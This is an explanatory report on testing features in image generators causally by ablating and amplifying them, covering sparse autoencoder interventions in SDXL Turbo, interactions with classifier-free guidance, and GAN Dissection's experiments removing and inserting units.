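# Ablation and amplification as causal tests of features in image generation models

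## What is a feature in an image generator, and why test it by intervening?

Ablation and amplification are two ways of testing what a part of a neural network does. In an image generator, the part is usually a *feature*, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for one visual property, such as tiger stripes. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. To ablate a feature, researchers set its contribution to zero, generate the image again from the same prompt and the same random start, and compare the two pictures. To amplify it, they multiply its existing contribution by a number greater than one and make the same comparison.

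If a feature's label is accurate, ablating the feature should reduce the labeled property in an image, and amplifying it should increase that property. Whether this happens, and what to conclude about the feature when it doesn't, is less obvious than it looks. One reason is that some features in SDXL Turbo, a well-studied model, produce light when pushed in one direction and shadow when pushed in the other, where one might expect only an absence of light.

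### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

SDXL Turbo is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise. During training, the training program mixes a real image *x* with random noise *ε* to get *z* = α*x* + σ*ε*. The network predicts the noise from *z*, and its error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new image, the sampling program starts from pure noise, runs the network to predict the noise, removes part of the predicted noise and repeats. Each round is a *denoising step*. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as coarse-to-fine refinement, with structure and detail becoming more coherent as the noise is removed.

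Generating an image in many steps is slow. Distillation speeds this up by training a student model to imitate a slow teacher in a few steps, or even one. The teacher here is SDXL, whose denoising network is three times the size of the one in earlier Stable Diffusion models (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023). The student, SDXL Turbo, needs only one to four steps.

Both models work on a compressed version of the image and use a *U-Net*, a network that shrinks its input along a down-sampling path, passes it through a bottleneck and enlarges it again along an up-sampling path. The prompt enters through *cross-attention*, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the U-Net. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a set of vectors. For each position in the image, the model then computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for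 each piece of the prompt, and takes a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. The result is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)·*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values and *d* is the length of a key. The word "dog" can therefore influence a position where a dog's ear is forming, while "grass" influences the position next to it. The U-Net repeats this at several depths, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. After an intervention on a feature, later layers therefore still receive the original prompt and may restore some of what the intervention removed.

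Many diffusion models also use *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade diversity for image quality. During training the program blanks out the condition (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At each denoising step the sampler then asks for both predictions and combines them:

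guided prediction = (1 + *w*) × prediction with prompt − *w* × prediction without prompt

For positive *w*, guidance extrapolates beyond the two predictions, exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes. If some component of the prediction is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, then *w* = 3 gives 1.1. SDXL uses guidance by default and SDXL Turbo does not, so a change to one of SDXL Turbo's features affects a single prediction and is simpler to interpret.

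### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single visual property, although neurons are the obvious place to look for one. For example, a neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network that stores properties as directions can hold many more of them than it has neurons, provided the directions are nearly at right angles and few properties are present at once. The activations in question in SDXL Turbo have 1,280 components, and a standard mathematical bound guarantees that a space of that size can hold about 1.8 million unit vectors, no two of which have a dot product above 0.3. Storing properties this way causes some interference between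 directions, and single neurons take part in several unrelated ones.

Some recent work disputes this account. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of mixed neurons. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change of size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of that same early classifier became easy to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the learned alternatives. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. These results come from classifiers and language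 models, and an image generator's U-Net may differ. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the *residual stream* (the running total to which each layer adds its update) but not in the neurons. The SDXL Turbo features come from updates to the residual stream, so on that view a method for separating directions would still be useful there.

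A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder uses the activation to assign each feature a coefficient, and most coefficients are zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed vector, that feature's *decoder direction*, and adds the results. Training pushes the sum towards the original activation while keeping the number of active features small.

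Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained such autoencoders on SDXL Turbo. They ran the model for one denoising step on 1.5 million prompts and recorded the updates that certain blocks of layers made to the residual stream. Each update covers a 16 by 16 grid of positions, so for a 512-pixel image one position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. That gave 384 million vectors per block. Each block got its own dictionary of 5,120 features, and all 256 positions share it: the feature for tiger texture has the same decoder direction in the top left corner as in the middle. Writing *S*(*r*, *i*, *j*) for the coefficient of feature *r* at position (*i*, *j*), and *f*(*r*) for its decoder direction, the approximation is

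update at (*i*, *j*) ≈ Σ *S*(*r*, *i*, *j*) · *f*(*r*), summed over all features *r*.

The coefficients of one feature over the whole grid form its *activation map*, which researchers usually lay over the finished image as a heatmap. In the autoencoders behind most of the published example images, the encoder keeps only the ten largest coefficients at each position and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative values among the ten. A feature's coefficient is therefore never negative unless an experimenter makes it so.

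Surkov and colleagues assessed the decomposition partly by checking how similar the images that most activate each feature are. They used *CLIP similarity*, which compares two images, or an image and a text, by how closely their representations agree in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For each feature, they drew ten images from the 5% that activated it most and compared them in pairs. In the block called down.2.1, the average similarity was 0.76 for features, 0.65 for neurons and 0.57 for random images, while images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features in this block are therefore moderately more specific than neurons. In another block, mid.0, the difference is smaller, with averages of 0.70 for features and 0.67 for neurons.

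The decomposition is also incomplete. With ten active features per position, the autoencoders account for between 59% and 74% of the variance in the updates. To see how much this affects the image, Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's real update with the autoencoder's version and compared the resulting images using *LPIPS*, a learned measure of how different two images look (higher means more different). The average difference was 0.15 to 0.26, depending on the block. They call these deviations minor, which seems fair for 0.15 and a little generous for 0.26.

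### The four blocks

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has eleven blocks that contain cross-attention. To decide where to train autoencoders, Surkov and colleagues switched off each block's whole update in turn and looked at the resulting images. Four blocks in the middle of the network mattered most. Switching off down.2.1 changed the entire composition, including the size and orientation of objects, while switching off up.0.1 removed most of the colour and texture. Users of the model already knew these two as the "composition" and "style" blocks, respectively. Switching off up.0.0 removed local detail but left the layout mostly alone, and the effect of switching off mid.0 was hard to describe.

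| Block | Suggested role | Examples of its features | Variance explained by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | kitchen interiors, sneakers, groups of people | 74% |
| mid.0 | unclear, perhaps abstract layout | left part of an animal's face, people in the background | 59% |
| up.0.0 | local detail | buttons on a suit, an animal's lower jaw | 64% |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture, style | tiger texture, water | 67% |

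Surkov and colleagues offer these roles as a preliminary hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are unclear. On their conference slides, they describe down.2.1 more loosely, as the place to change style or add an object. They also built an editing benchmark that moves features from one image's generation into another's, choosing the features that most strongly distinguish the two images. Edits of colour, material, background and style drew mostly on up.0.1, as the hypothesis predicts, and the other edits drew mostly on up.0.0. But the procedure hardly ever picked features from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because that block had shown large effects when they worked by hand.

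### Why the images that activate a feature are not enough

To produce labels like those in the table, a researcher or a vision-language model usually collects the images on which a feature is most active, studies the heatmaps and names what they have in common. This establishes a correlation, such as that there tends to be a kitchen when the feature is active. It doesn't show whether the feature helps to produce the kitchen, only detects that one is forming, or tracks something that usually appears with kitchens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states the rule for the whole field that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens.

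In SDXL Turbo, looking at where a feature is active can give the wrong idea of what it does. Surkov and colleagues generated a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party and examined the most active features in each block. Feature 2881 of down.2.1 was active on the suit, so "suit" seems a natural label. But the other images that activated it, and the images it produced when the researchers switched it on alone under an empty prompt, suggested costumed characters in a festive scene. In up.0.0, most of the nine features they examined had activating images that were easy to interpret, but only six of the nine had the expected effect when the researchers turned them down and up. Feature 2648, for example, was active on pavilions, but changing it did not have the expected effect. These examples are enough to show that such features exist, but they are judgements by eye about a single prompt, so the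 proportion means little.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured this gap in language models by scoring thousands of features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. An input score measured whether the words that activate a feature match the words its decoder direction favours. An output score measured whether boosting the feature makes the model more likely to produce those favoured words. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary" but was nearly useless for steering. Another steered the model towards fluent text about hair, even though the words that activated it had no overlap with the words it favoured. Early layers held mostly features like the first, and late layers mostly features like the second. Something similar may be happening in mid.0, where heatmaps and activating images agree well but interventions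 barely alter the picture, though nobody has computed these scores for it here.

Researchers can check features more strictly in a model so small that its true features are known in advance. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, and matched each true feature to the closest decoder direction. In a poorly trained autoencoder, all 22 passed the usual standard for a match, but 17 were causally inert, meaning the matched feature never became active when the true one was present. A well-trained autoencoder still had two inert matches out of 22. Ablation exposes inert matches because removing a feature that was never active changes nothing. Yet in some of these cases, pushing along the same decoder direction still steered the output quite precisely, so a researcher who ran only one of the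 two tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The two tests add different things to the correlation. Ablation concerns the image at hand: with everything else left as it was, what did this feature contribute at its natural strength? A clear loss is good evidence that the model was using the feature. No visible change is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information, or later layers may recover it from the prompt. (Surkov and colleagues use the word "ablation" more broadly, including for subtracting several times what was present, which asks something else.)

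Amplification shows how adding more of the decoder direction affects the layers that use it. Its effects are often easier to see, and it can reveal an influence too weak to notice at natural strength. But a large enough increase pushes activations to values that rarely or never occurred in training. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified their "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over. This shows that the intervention changed the output, but it is weak evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

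## What exactly is done when a feature is switched off or boosted?

Surkov and colleagues change SDXL Turbo's features in three ways. All three add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to a block's output, but they differ in how the experimenter sets that multiple and what else the block can contribute.

### Adding, scaling and isolating

The simplest method is to add a fixed amount. The experimenter marks some positions on the grid, picks a strength α and computes

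new update at (*i*, *j*) = update at (*i*, *j*) + *A*(*i*, *j*) · *f*(*r*)

where *A*(*i*, *j*) is α at the marked positions and 0 everywhere else. Every decoder direction has length 1, so α is also the length of the added vector. The feature's own activity plays no part in this formula, which is why the method can put tiger stripes on a pirate's face. This is injection. In the researchers' editing app the user paints the positions with a brush, and one published series of texture edits used a strength of 240.

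A negative α is a rather crude way to subtract a feature because it removes the same amount at each position, regardless of the feature's coefficient there. If the coefficient is 4 at one position and 0 at the next, subtracting 2 from both leaves 2 and −2, which weakens the feature at the first position and pushes it below zero at the second.

*D-Scope* (2026) uses the same kind of addition in a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator. A segmentation model outlines an object, and the program adds the decoder direction only at the positions the object covers. The prompt, starting noise, mask and sampling settings stay fixed while the strength of the addition varies, so any difference between the images comes from the strength.

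Scaling uses the feature's own activation map instead of a painted one:

new update at (*i*, *j*) = update at (*i*, *j*) + β · *S*(*r*, *i*, *j*) · *f*(*r*)

The feature's coefficient changes from *S* to (1 + β)*S*, where β is the *modulation factor*. Where the feature is inactive, *S* is zero, so scaling has no effect. The encoder keeps only the ten highest-ranked features at each position, so a feature that ranks eleventh also gets a coefficient of zero, even if it only just missed the cut. Some of a feature's influence may therefore survive an ablation because the autoencoder never recorded it.

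The last method turns one feature on by itself, under an empty prompt:

new output at (*i*, *j*) = input at (*i*, *j*) + γ · *k* · μ(*r*) · *f*(*r*)

This test removes the block's entire usual update. μ(*r*) is the feature's average coefficient where it is active, estimated from 50,000 examples. *k* is the number of features normally active at a position, which is ten here. Multiplying by *k* is meant to make up for the strength lost by removing the other nine features. If μ(*r*) is 2 and γ is 1, the feature gets a coefficient of 20 at every position. The published images use γ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. On their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues call this test new to the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms and say that nobody had explored it in language models.

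The feature is isolated only within that one block, since the rest of the network runs as usual. With the random start that Surkov and colleagues used, the empty prompt already produces something like a painting of green and brown nature, so greenery in one of these images is poor evidence that the feature stands for plants.

Still, in down.2.1, the "composition" block, the empty-prompt images generally match what the features seem to represent. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each feature based on images that activate it, without seeing the empty-prompt images. The average CLIP similarity between caption and empty-prompt image was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for images that activate the feature. Random images scored 0.12.

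In a model with many denoising steps, the experimenter also has to choose when to intervene. Surkov and colleagues compared different timings over 25 steps. Intervening throughout changed the image a great deal, while starting later kept more of the original. Features in up.0.1, the "style" block, began to take effect later than those in down.2.1. A feature that seems to have no effect may therefore have been changed at the wrong time.

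### Why they add vectors directly

An obvious alternative would be to run the update through the autoencoder, change one coefficient, decode the result and pass that on. The trouble is that the decoded version differs from the original even when nobody has changed a coefficient:

update = reconstruction + error

Passing on the reconstruction removes the reconstruction error as well as whatever the experimenter meant to remove. The earlier LPIPS comparison showed that this replacement alone changes the image, and a subtle feature could easily have a smaller effect than the replacement does. To avoid this problem, Surkov and colleagues add and subtract decoder directions directly.

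The same idea appears in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which uses sparse autoencoders to reduce gender, age and race bias in generated faces. The program decodes the coefficients before and after the change, subtracts one result from the other and adds the difference to the original activation. The decoder's constant offset cancels, as do all the features that stayed the same. What remains for each altered feature is

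(new coefficient − old coefficient) · decoder direction

For scaling, the difference between the coefficients is β*S*, which gives the formula above. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a method for removing unwanted styles and objects from Stable Diffusion's images, gets nearly the same result by decoding the changed coefficients and keeping the error term.

Adding vectors directly doesn't correct errors in the autoencoder's estimate of *S*, however. Setting a coefficient to zero also doesn't remove everything along the feature's direction, because decoder directions overlap. If another feature has a coefficient of 5, and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the ablated one, it still contributes 1.5 along the ablated direction. Ablation removes the part of the activation that the autoencoder assigns to this feature, but later layers may still receive some of the same signal from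 other features.

### Off, and past off

Take a feature with a coefficient of 2 at some position:

| β | New coefficient | What the intervention is |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −10 | reversal |
| −2 | −2 | reversal |
| −1 | 0 | ablation |
| −0.5 | 1 | partial suppression |
| 0 | 2 | no change |
| +1 | 4 | amplification |
| +6 | 14 | amplification |

The distinction between ablation and reversal matters when reading the published images. In their case study of a sloth at a barbecue, Surkov and colleagues compare β = −6 with β = +6 and describe the −6 images as "turning off" the features, but β = −6 reverses them. If a string of lights vanishes at −6, we can't tell from that image whether ablation at β = −1 would have removed it or whether the stronger intervention was needed.

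The encoder never produces a negative coefficient, so in ordinary generation this feature contributes either a positive amount or nothing. (The activation as a whole can still point somewhat against the feature's direction, since other features may add up that way.) Later layers were never trained on a contribution of −10 from this feature, so they may respond to it differently than to the feature's absence. A coefficient of 14 could be just as unnatural if the feature rarely exceeds 3.

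The two pushes are also symmetric around the feature's natural value of 2, not around zero. To compare true ablation with an equal push upwards, one would compare β = −1, which removes the feature, with β = +1, which doubles it.

Cywiński and Deja use "ablated" in the same loose way. Wherever a selected feature's coefficient exceeds its average over a set of validation images, their program replaces it with

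negative multiplier × average coefficient on images of the concept × current coefficient

If the average on images of the concept were 1.5, a multiplier of −1 would turn a coefficient of 2 into −3, and a multiplier of −30 would turn it into −90. The researchers use −1 for styles and between −1 and −30 for objects, but never zero. When a prompt asked for a targeted style, a classifier failed to find that style in 96.76% of the images. This is good evidence that reversal can remove a style, though we can infer little from it about how much of the style a coefficient of zero would have removed.

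Papers define strength differently, so their values need to be converted before they can be compared. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* multiplies the coefficients of features for old age by 3, which corresponds to β = +2. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses β for strength, but defines it as the size of the added vector relative to the activations' standard deviation.

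Switching a feature off can mean setting its coefficient to zero (*zero ablation*) or replacing it with its average over many images (*mean ablation*). The choice hardly matters for a rare feature. If the coefficient is 2 at 3% of positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is only 0.06. If the feature is instead active at 90% of positions, the average is 1.8, and mean ablation barely changes it where it is active. Zero ablation then removes everything the feature contributes, including a part that later layers may rely on in nearly every image, while mean ablation removes only what distinguishes this image from a typical one. Zero is a natural choice for sparse features, which are zero most of the time, but a harsher one for a whole block, whose update is hardly ever zero in normal use.

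### What should equal pushes up and down do?

Surkov and colleagues note that some features have opposite effects at −6 and +6, but they don't derive the effects the scaling formula implies. The derivation below and the split of the results that follows it are this report's own analysis.

Let *m*(β) be some number measured from the image, such as the average brightness of a jacket, when the modulation factor is β. The untouched image gives *m*(0). If the network responds smoothly, a small push changes *m* in proportion to its size:

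*m*(β) ≈ *m*(0) + β*g*

The slope *g* adds up the contributions of all positions. At each one, it multiplies the feature's coefficient by the rate at which *m* changes when the experimenter adds a little of the decoder direction there. Replacing β with −β gives

*m*(−β) ≈ *m*(0) − β*g*

If boosting a feature slightly brightens a jacket in the image by 3 units, reducing it by the same amount should darken the jacket by about 3. Small changes in opposite directions should have opposite effects by default in a smooth network. This doesn't require a special feature that stores "light" at one end and "shadow" at the other.

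A factor of 6 isn't a small change, though. The next term in the approximation is proportional to β², so it has the same sign whether β is positive or negative. Going from β = 1 to β = 6 multiplies the first term by 6 and this one by 36. Some properties are also bounded on one side. For example, a picture with three umbrellas can gain a dozen but lose only three. Experimenters therefore have to measure whether the effects at +6 and −6 still mirror each other.

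One way to measure it is to split the results into an odd part, which changes sign with the push, and an even part, which doesn't:

odd part = [*m*(β) − *m*(−β)] / 2

even part = [*m*(β) + *m*(−β)] / 2 − *m*(0)

Suppose the jacket's brightness is 100 in the untouched image, 130 after the push up and 80 after the push down. All values in this example and the table are invented. The odd part is (130 − 80)/2 = 25, and the even part is (130 + 80)/2 − 100 = 5. Together they reproduce the brightness after the push up, 100 + 5 + 25 = 130, and after the push down, 100 + 5 − 25 = 80.

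The change from pushing a feature up is the even part plus the odd part, and the change from pushing it down is the even part minus the odd part. The two changes have opposite signs exactly when the odd part is larger in magnitude than the even part. Counterpart effects in the strong sense, where the changes are opposite in sign and similar in size, require the odd part to be much larger.

| Case | Untouched | Pushed up | Pushed down | Odd part | Even part |
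|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter one way, darker the other | 100 | 130 | 80 | 25 | 5 |
| Only the push up has an effect | 100 | 130 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Both pushes blur the image (*m* is sharpness) | 100 | 70 | 74 | −2 | −28 |

General damage, such as the blurring in the last row, shows up in the even part because it happens whichever way the experimenter pushes. But if only the downward push damages the image, perhaps because −10 is further outside the feature's normal range than 14, the damage divides equally between the even and odd parts. Repeating the test at half the strength helps, because halving β should halve the odd part and cut the even part to about a quarter while the approximation holds.

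Splitting the effect into odd and even parts requires a measure that can rise or fall from its value for the untouched image, such as brightness or the amount of blue minus the amount of orange. LPIPS is unsuitable because it measures distance from the untouched image, so it is zero there and can only rise. If one push brightens a scene and the opposite push darkens it, both might score 0.4. The odd part would then be 0 and the even part 0.4, which would look like pure damage even though the effects are exact opposites.

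### The same push can count once, five times or nine times

Surkov and colleagues also use their SDXL Turbo features in SDXL, without retraining the autoencoders. SDXL uses guidance, so the experimenter has two predictions to intervene on at each denoising step, instead of the one in SDXL Turbo.

*On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) writes guidance as

guided prediction = *w* × prediction with prompt + (1 − *w*) × prediction without prompt

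This is the earlier formula, except that *w* here is one greater than in Ho and Salimans. With the default value of 5 in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL* documentation, the guided prediction is five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one.

Assume that adding a feature shifts either prediction by the same amount, δ. This is a linear approximation, and it ignores how the prompt might alter the feature's effect. The shift in the guided prediction then depends on where the experimenter adds the feature:

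| Where the feature goes | Shift in the guided prediction | At *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to both predictions | *w*δ + (1 − *w*)δ = δ | 1δ |
| Added to the prompted prediction only | *w*δ | 5δ |
| Added to the prompted one, subtracted from the unprompted one | *w*δ − (1 − *w*)δ = (2*w* − 1)δ | 9δ |

Surkov and colleagues tried all three placements with feature 4977 of up.0.1 ("tiger texture"). Adding it to both predictions produced no visible tiger texture, even at double the strength. Adding it only to the prompted prediction worked. Adding it to the prompted prediction and subtracting it from the unprompted one worked best, and they recommend this for models with guidance.

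At the default weight, the approximation predicts shifts of 2δ (after the doubling), 5δ and 9δ, which matches the order they found. But their preferred method had almost twice the effective strength of the prompted-only version, so the images can't show whether subtracting the feature from the unprompted prediction is better in itself or only makes the intervention stronger. A fairer test would multiply the prompted-only strength by 1.8 and compare again.

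The approximation doesn't fully explain why the texture disappeared when Surkov and colleagues added the feature to both predictions, since a shift of 2δ would remain. They say that the two effects inhibit each other, and a small departure from the approximation would be enough for that. Suppose the feature shifts the prompted prediction by 1 and the unprompted one by 1.25, which is plausible if the prompt competes with the feature. At *w* = 5 the guided shift is 5 × 1 − 4 × 1.25 = 0. With an unprompted shift of 1.5 it would be −1, and adding the feature would push the image away from tiger stripes. An experimenter who saw this might wrongly conclude that the feature suppresses stripes, when guidance had reversed the sign of its effect.

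With scaling, the amount added also depends on how active the feature is in each prediction. If a feature is active only when the prompt is present, scaling it changes only the prompted prediction, so the change is multiplied by the full *w* even if the program intervenes on both. This probably doesn't hold for the whole generation, because both predictions start from the same partly denoised image, and a dog already taking shape there can activate the feature in the unprompted prediction too. Cywiński and Deja found this in Stable Diffusion, where a simple classifier they trained to recognise the object in an image from the features active in the unprompted prediction alone became more accurate as denoising went on. Their program applies the autoencoder to both predictions, so the same multiplier may well have a stronger effect in early steps than in late ones.

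Other researchers avoid much of this by intervening only on the prompted prediction. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* does so for images, and *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) does so for music and other audio, using positive strengths to add a concept and negative ones to remove it. The feature's effect then keeps its sign, but the guidance weight still multiplies it. A strength of 1 in a model with guidance at *w* = 5 corresponds roughly to a strength of 5 in SDXL Turbo.

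## What did the first experiments that both removed and inserted features find?

Removing a part of an image generator and then switching the same part on elsewhere goes back to *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass, with no denoising steps. During training, a second network learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that pass as real. The GANs in this study took no text prompt, and each had learned a single type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms.

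The lack of a prompt makes the results easier to interpret in one respect, because later layers can't use a prompt to restore a deleted object. If an object still appears after the researchers try to remove it, the information about it must have come from activations they didn't change.

Radford, Metz and Chintala had already tested removal in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015). They drew 52 boxes around windows in a sample of 150 generated bedrooms and fitted a simple classifier to find the channels that were active inside the boxes. When they switched off all 200 of those channels across the whole image, most of the windows disappeared and other objects took their place. *GAN Dissection* added insertion and a common scale for measuring both interventions.

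### Matching units to objects

The experiments act on *units*, which are single channels of a layer. Each unit has one number at each position of the image, much as a sparse autoencoder's feature does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) specify in a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, that most of the interventions took place in layer 4, which has 512 units on an 8 by 8 grid. Each position therefore corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in the finished 256-pixel image.

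To find out which units go with which objects, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, on the generated images. For each unit, their program enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold, and compared them with the pixels labeled "tree", "table" and so on. The score is *intersection over union* (IoU):

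IoU = area where the unit is active and the object is present / area where at least one of these is true

One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for overlap with tables. If the unit's active area and the table each covered 100 pixels, they would share about 51 pixels at that score, which is more overlap than one might expect from 0.34. The matched tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit wasn't responding to just one pattern of pixels.

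The labels agreed fairly well with human judgement. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, people largely agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units. The segmentation method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201, and most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. The segmentation model had no suitable class for some of the units the method missed. One of these was active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures.

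### Forcing units off and on

An IoU score is still only a correlation. To test causation, Bau and colleagues took a set of units and forced their values at chosen positions:

- ablation: value → 0
- insertion: value → *k*

For each unit and object class, the constant *k* is the unit's average activation where that class is present. Insertion resembles injection but overwrites the old value. If *k* is 3, a unit at 0 rises to 3, while a unit already at 2.9 barely changes. Ablation here sets the unit to exactly zero, without reversing it.

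The researchers then compared how much of the object the segmentation model found in the two altered images. They call the result the *average causal effect*:

average causal effect = average amount of the object after insertion − average amount after ablation

They divide both amounts by how much of the object the generator normally produces, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones. As an invented example, suppose doors normally cover 2% of an image, 5% after insertion and 0.5% after ablation. The average causal effect is then (5 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25. A set of units that gave 6.5% after insertion and 2% after ablation would also score 2.25, even though ablating them removed no doors. Apart from the scaling, the average causal effect is twice the odd part defined earlier. It omits the even part, which would distinguish these two cases, so the separate removal and insertion results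 are more informative than the combined score.

Objects tended to depend on several units, so the program also had to find a good set. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try. Instead, the program gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, applied both interventions in proportion to the weights, and adjusted them to increase the average causal effect while keeping the weights small. It then kept the 20 units with the largest weights. Because this procedure optimizes the combined effect of ablation and insertion, it can select a unit that is useful for one but nearly useless for the other.

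### Removing flaws, with a control

Zeroing any 20 units might change a picture, so a removal experiment needs a comparison with randomly chosen units. Bau and colleagues made this comparison for units that seemed to cause visual flaws, or *artifacts*. They spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that most activated each unit in layer 4 and flagging 20 units whose images had obvious defects.

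They measured image quality by *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. On 10,000 images that strongly activated the flagged units, ablating those units reduced FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

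This is strong evidence that the flagged units contributed to the flaws. However, the improvement was measured on images that activated these units strongly, and the average over all the generator's images would probably be smaller. The experiment also didn't test the reverse, whether forcing the units on would spoil a clean image.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short later version of *GAN Dissection*, reports different values but the same pattern. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, got more mixed results. They tested an automatic procedure from *GAN Dissection* on 1,000 flawed images from each of three generators. The procedure flags a unit if the images that activate it most have a poor FID.

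| Images | Original FID | Flagged units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues (2018) | 43.16 | 27.14 | 43.17 |
| Bau and colleagues (2019) | 52.87 | 32.11 | 52.27 |
| Tousi and colleagues, churches | 46.95 | 40.66 | 53.43 |
| Tousi and colleagues, bedrooms | 61.17 | 48.48 | 67.46 |
| Tousi and colleagues, faces | 36.16 | 44.37 | 42.10 |

Distances are comparable only within a row, because the sets of images differ. For faces, ablating the automatically chosen units made the pictures worse, and slightly more so than ablating random units. Random ablation was also harmful in all three of Tousi and colleagues' generators. By default, they ablated 20% of a layer's units, which would be about 100 out of 512. This may explain why random ablation was harmful in their experiments but harmless in *GAN Dissection*.

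Tousi and colleagues also looked at why some flaws survived ablation. In one case, an error in a church's texture remained after they ablated the 20 highest-scoring units, because those 20 didn't include all the units that shared the error. Ablating 15 related units they had picked by hand removed it. Ablating progressively more units shrank a stain in one image, but it also degraded the trees and the church.

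### People vanished and chairs shrank

The best-known removals in *GAN Dissection* come from a model that generates images of conference rooms. For each of five object classes, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 of the 512 units over the whole image and counted the object's remaining pixels in 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

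Bau and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how far the generator has learned to produce a scene with or without an object. Chairs more or less define a conference room, so the generator has not learned to produce one without them. Windows provide some support for this explanation, since they were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers point out that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, a pattern that would appear in the training photographs. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows, which a pixel count would record as a successful removal.

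The window comparison is useful because it keeps the object the same and changes the room. But each type of room has its own generator, and the number of units that contribute to windows may differ between them. In the living-room generator, 65 units in layer 4 matched sofas. If a similar number contribute to chairs in the conference-room generator, ablating 20 would leave most of them active, and one would expect the chairs to shrink. The texture error that survived a 20-unit ablation shows that this can happen. The two explanations are also compatible, since an object that appears in nearly every training image may well have more units. One could try to separate them by ablating progressively more chair units and checking whether the chairs disappear before the rest of the room degrades.

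In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units that best matched trees in church scenes, which reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. Other objects changed little, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the generator had computed parts of the building that the trees then hid.

Part of the filling-in may have a simpler cause. *Difference-in-Differences* (2020), a study of the same kind of GAN, found that *pixel normalisation*, which rescales the activations at each position to a standard overall size, fills in the area left by an ablated object. Suppose the activations at one position are 4 for "tree" and 3 for "building". Their combined length is 5, so rescaling to a length of 1 gives 0.8 and 0.6. If the tree activation is set to zero before rescaling, the building activation becomes 1 instead of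 0.6. Ablating one feature in such a network can therefore unintentionally strengthen another at the same position.

### Doors in walls, but not in the sky

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues returned to the church generator and set 20 door units to values typical of doors at a single position in layer 4. A door appeared if the position was in a suitable part of a building, such as one that already had a window or bricks. The door's size, orientation, material and style suited the building, although the intervention was the same every time. If there was already a door, the intervention could enlarge it. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

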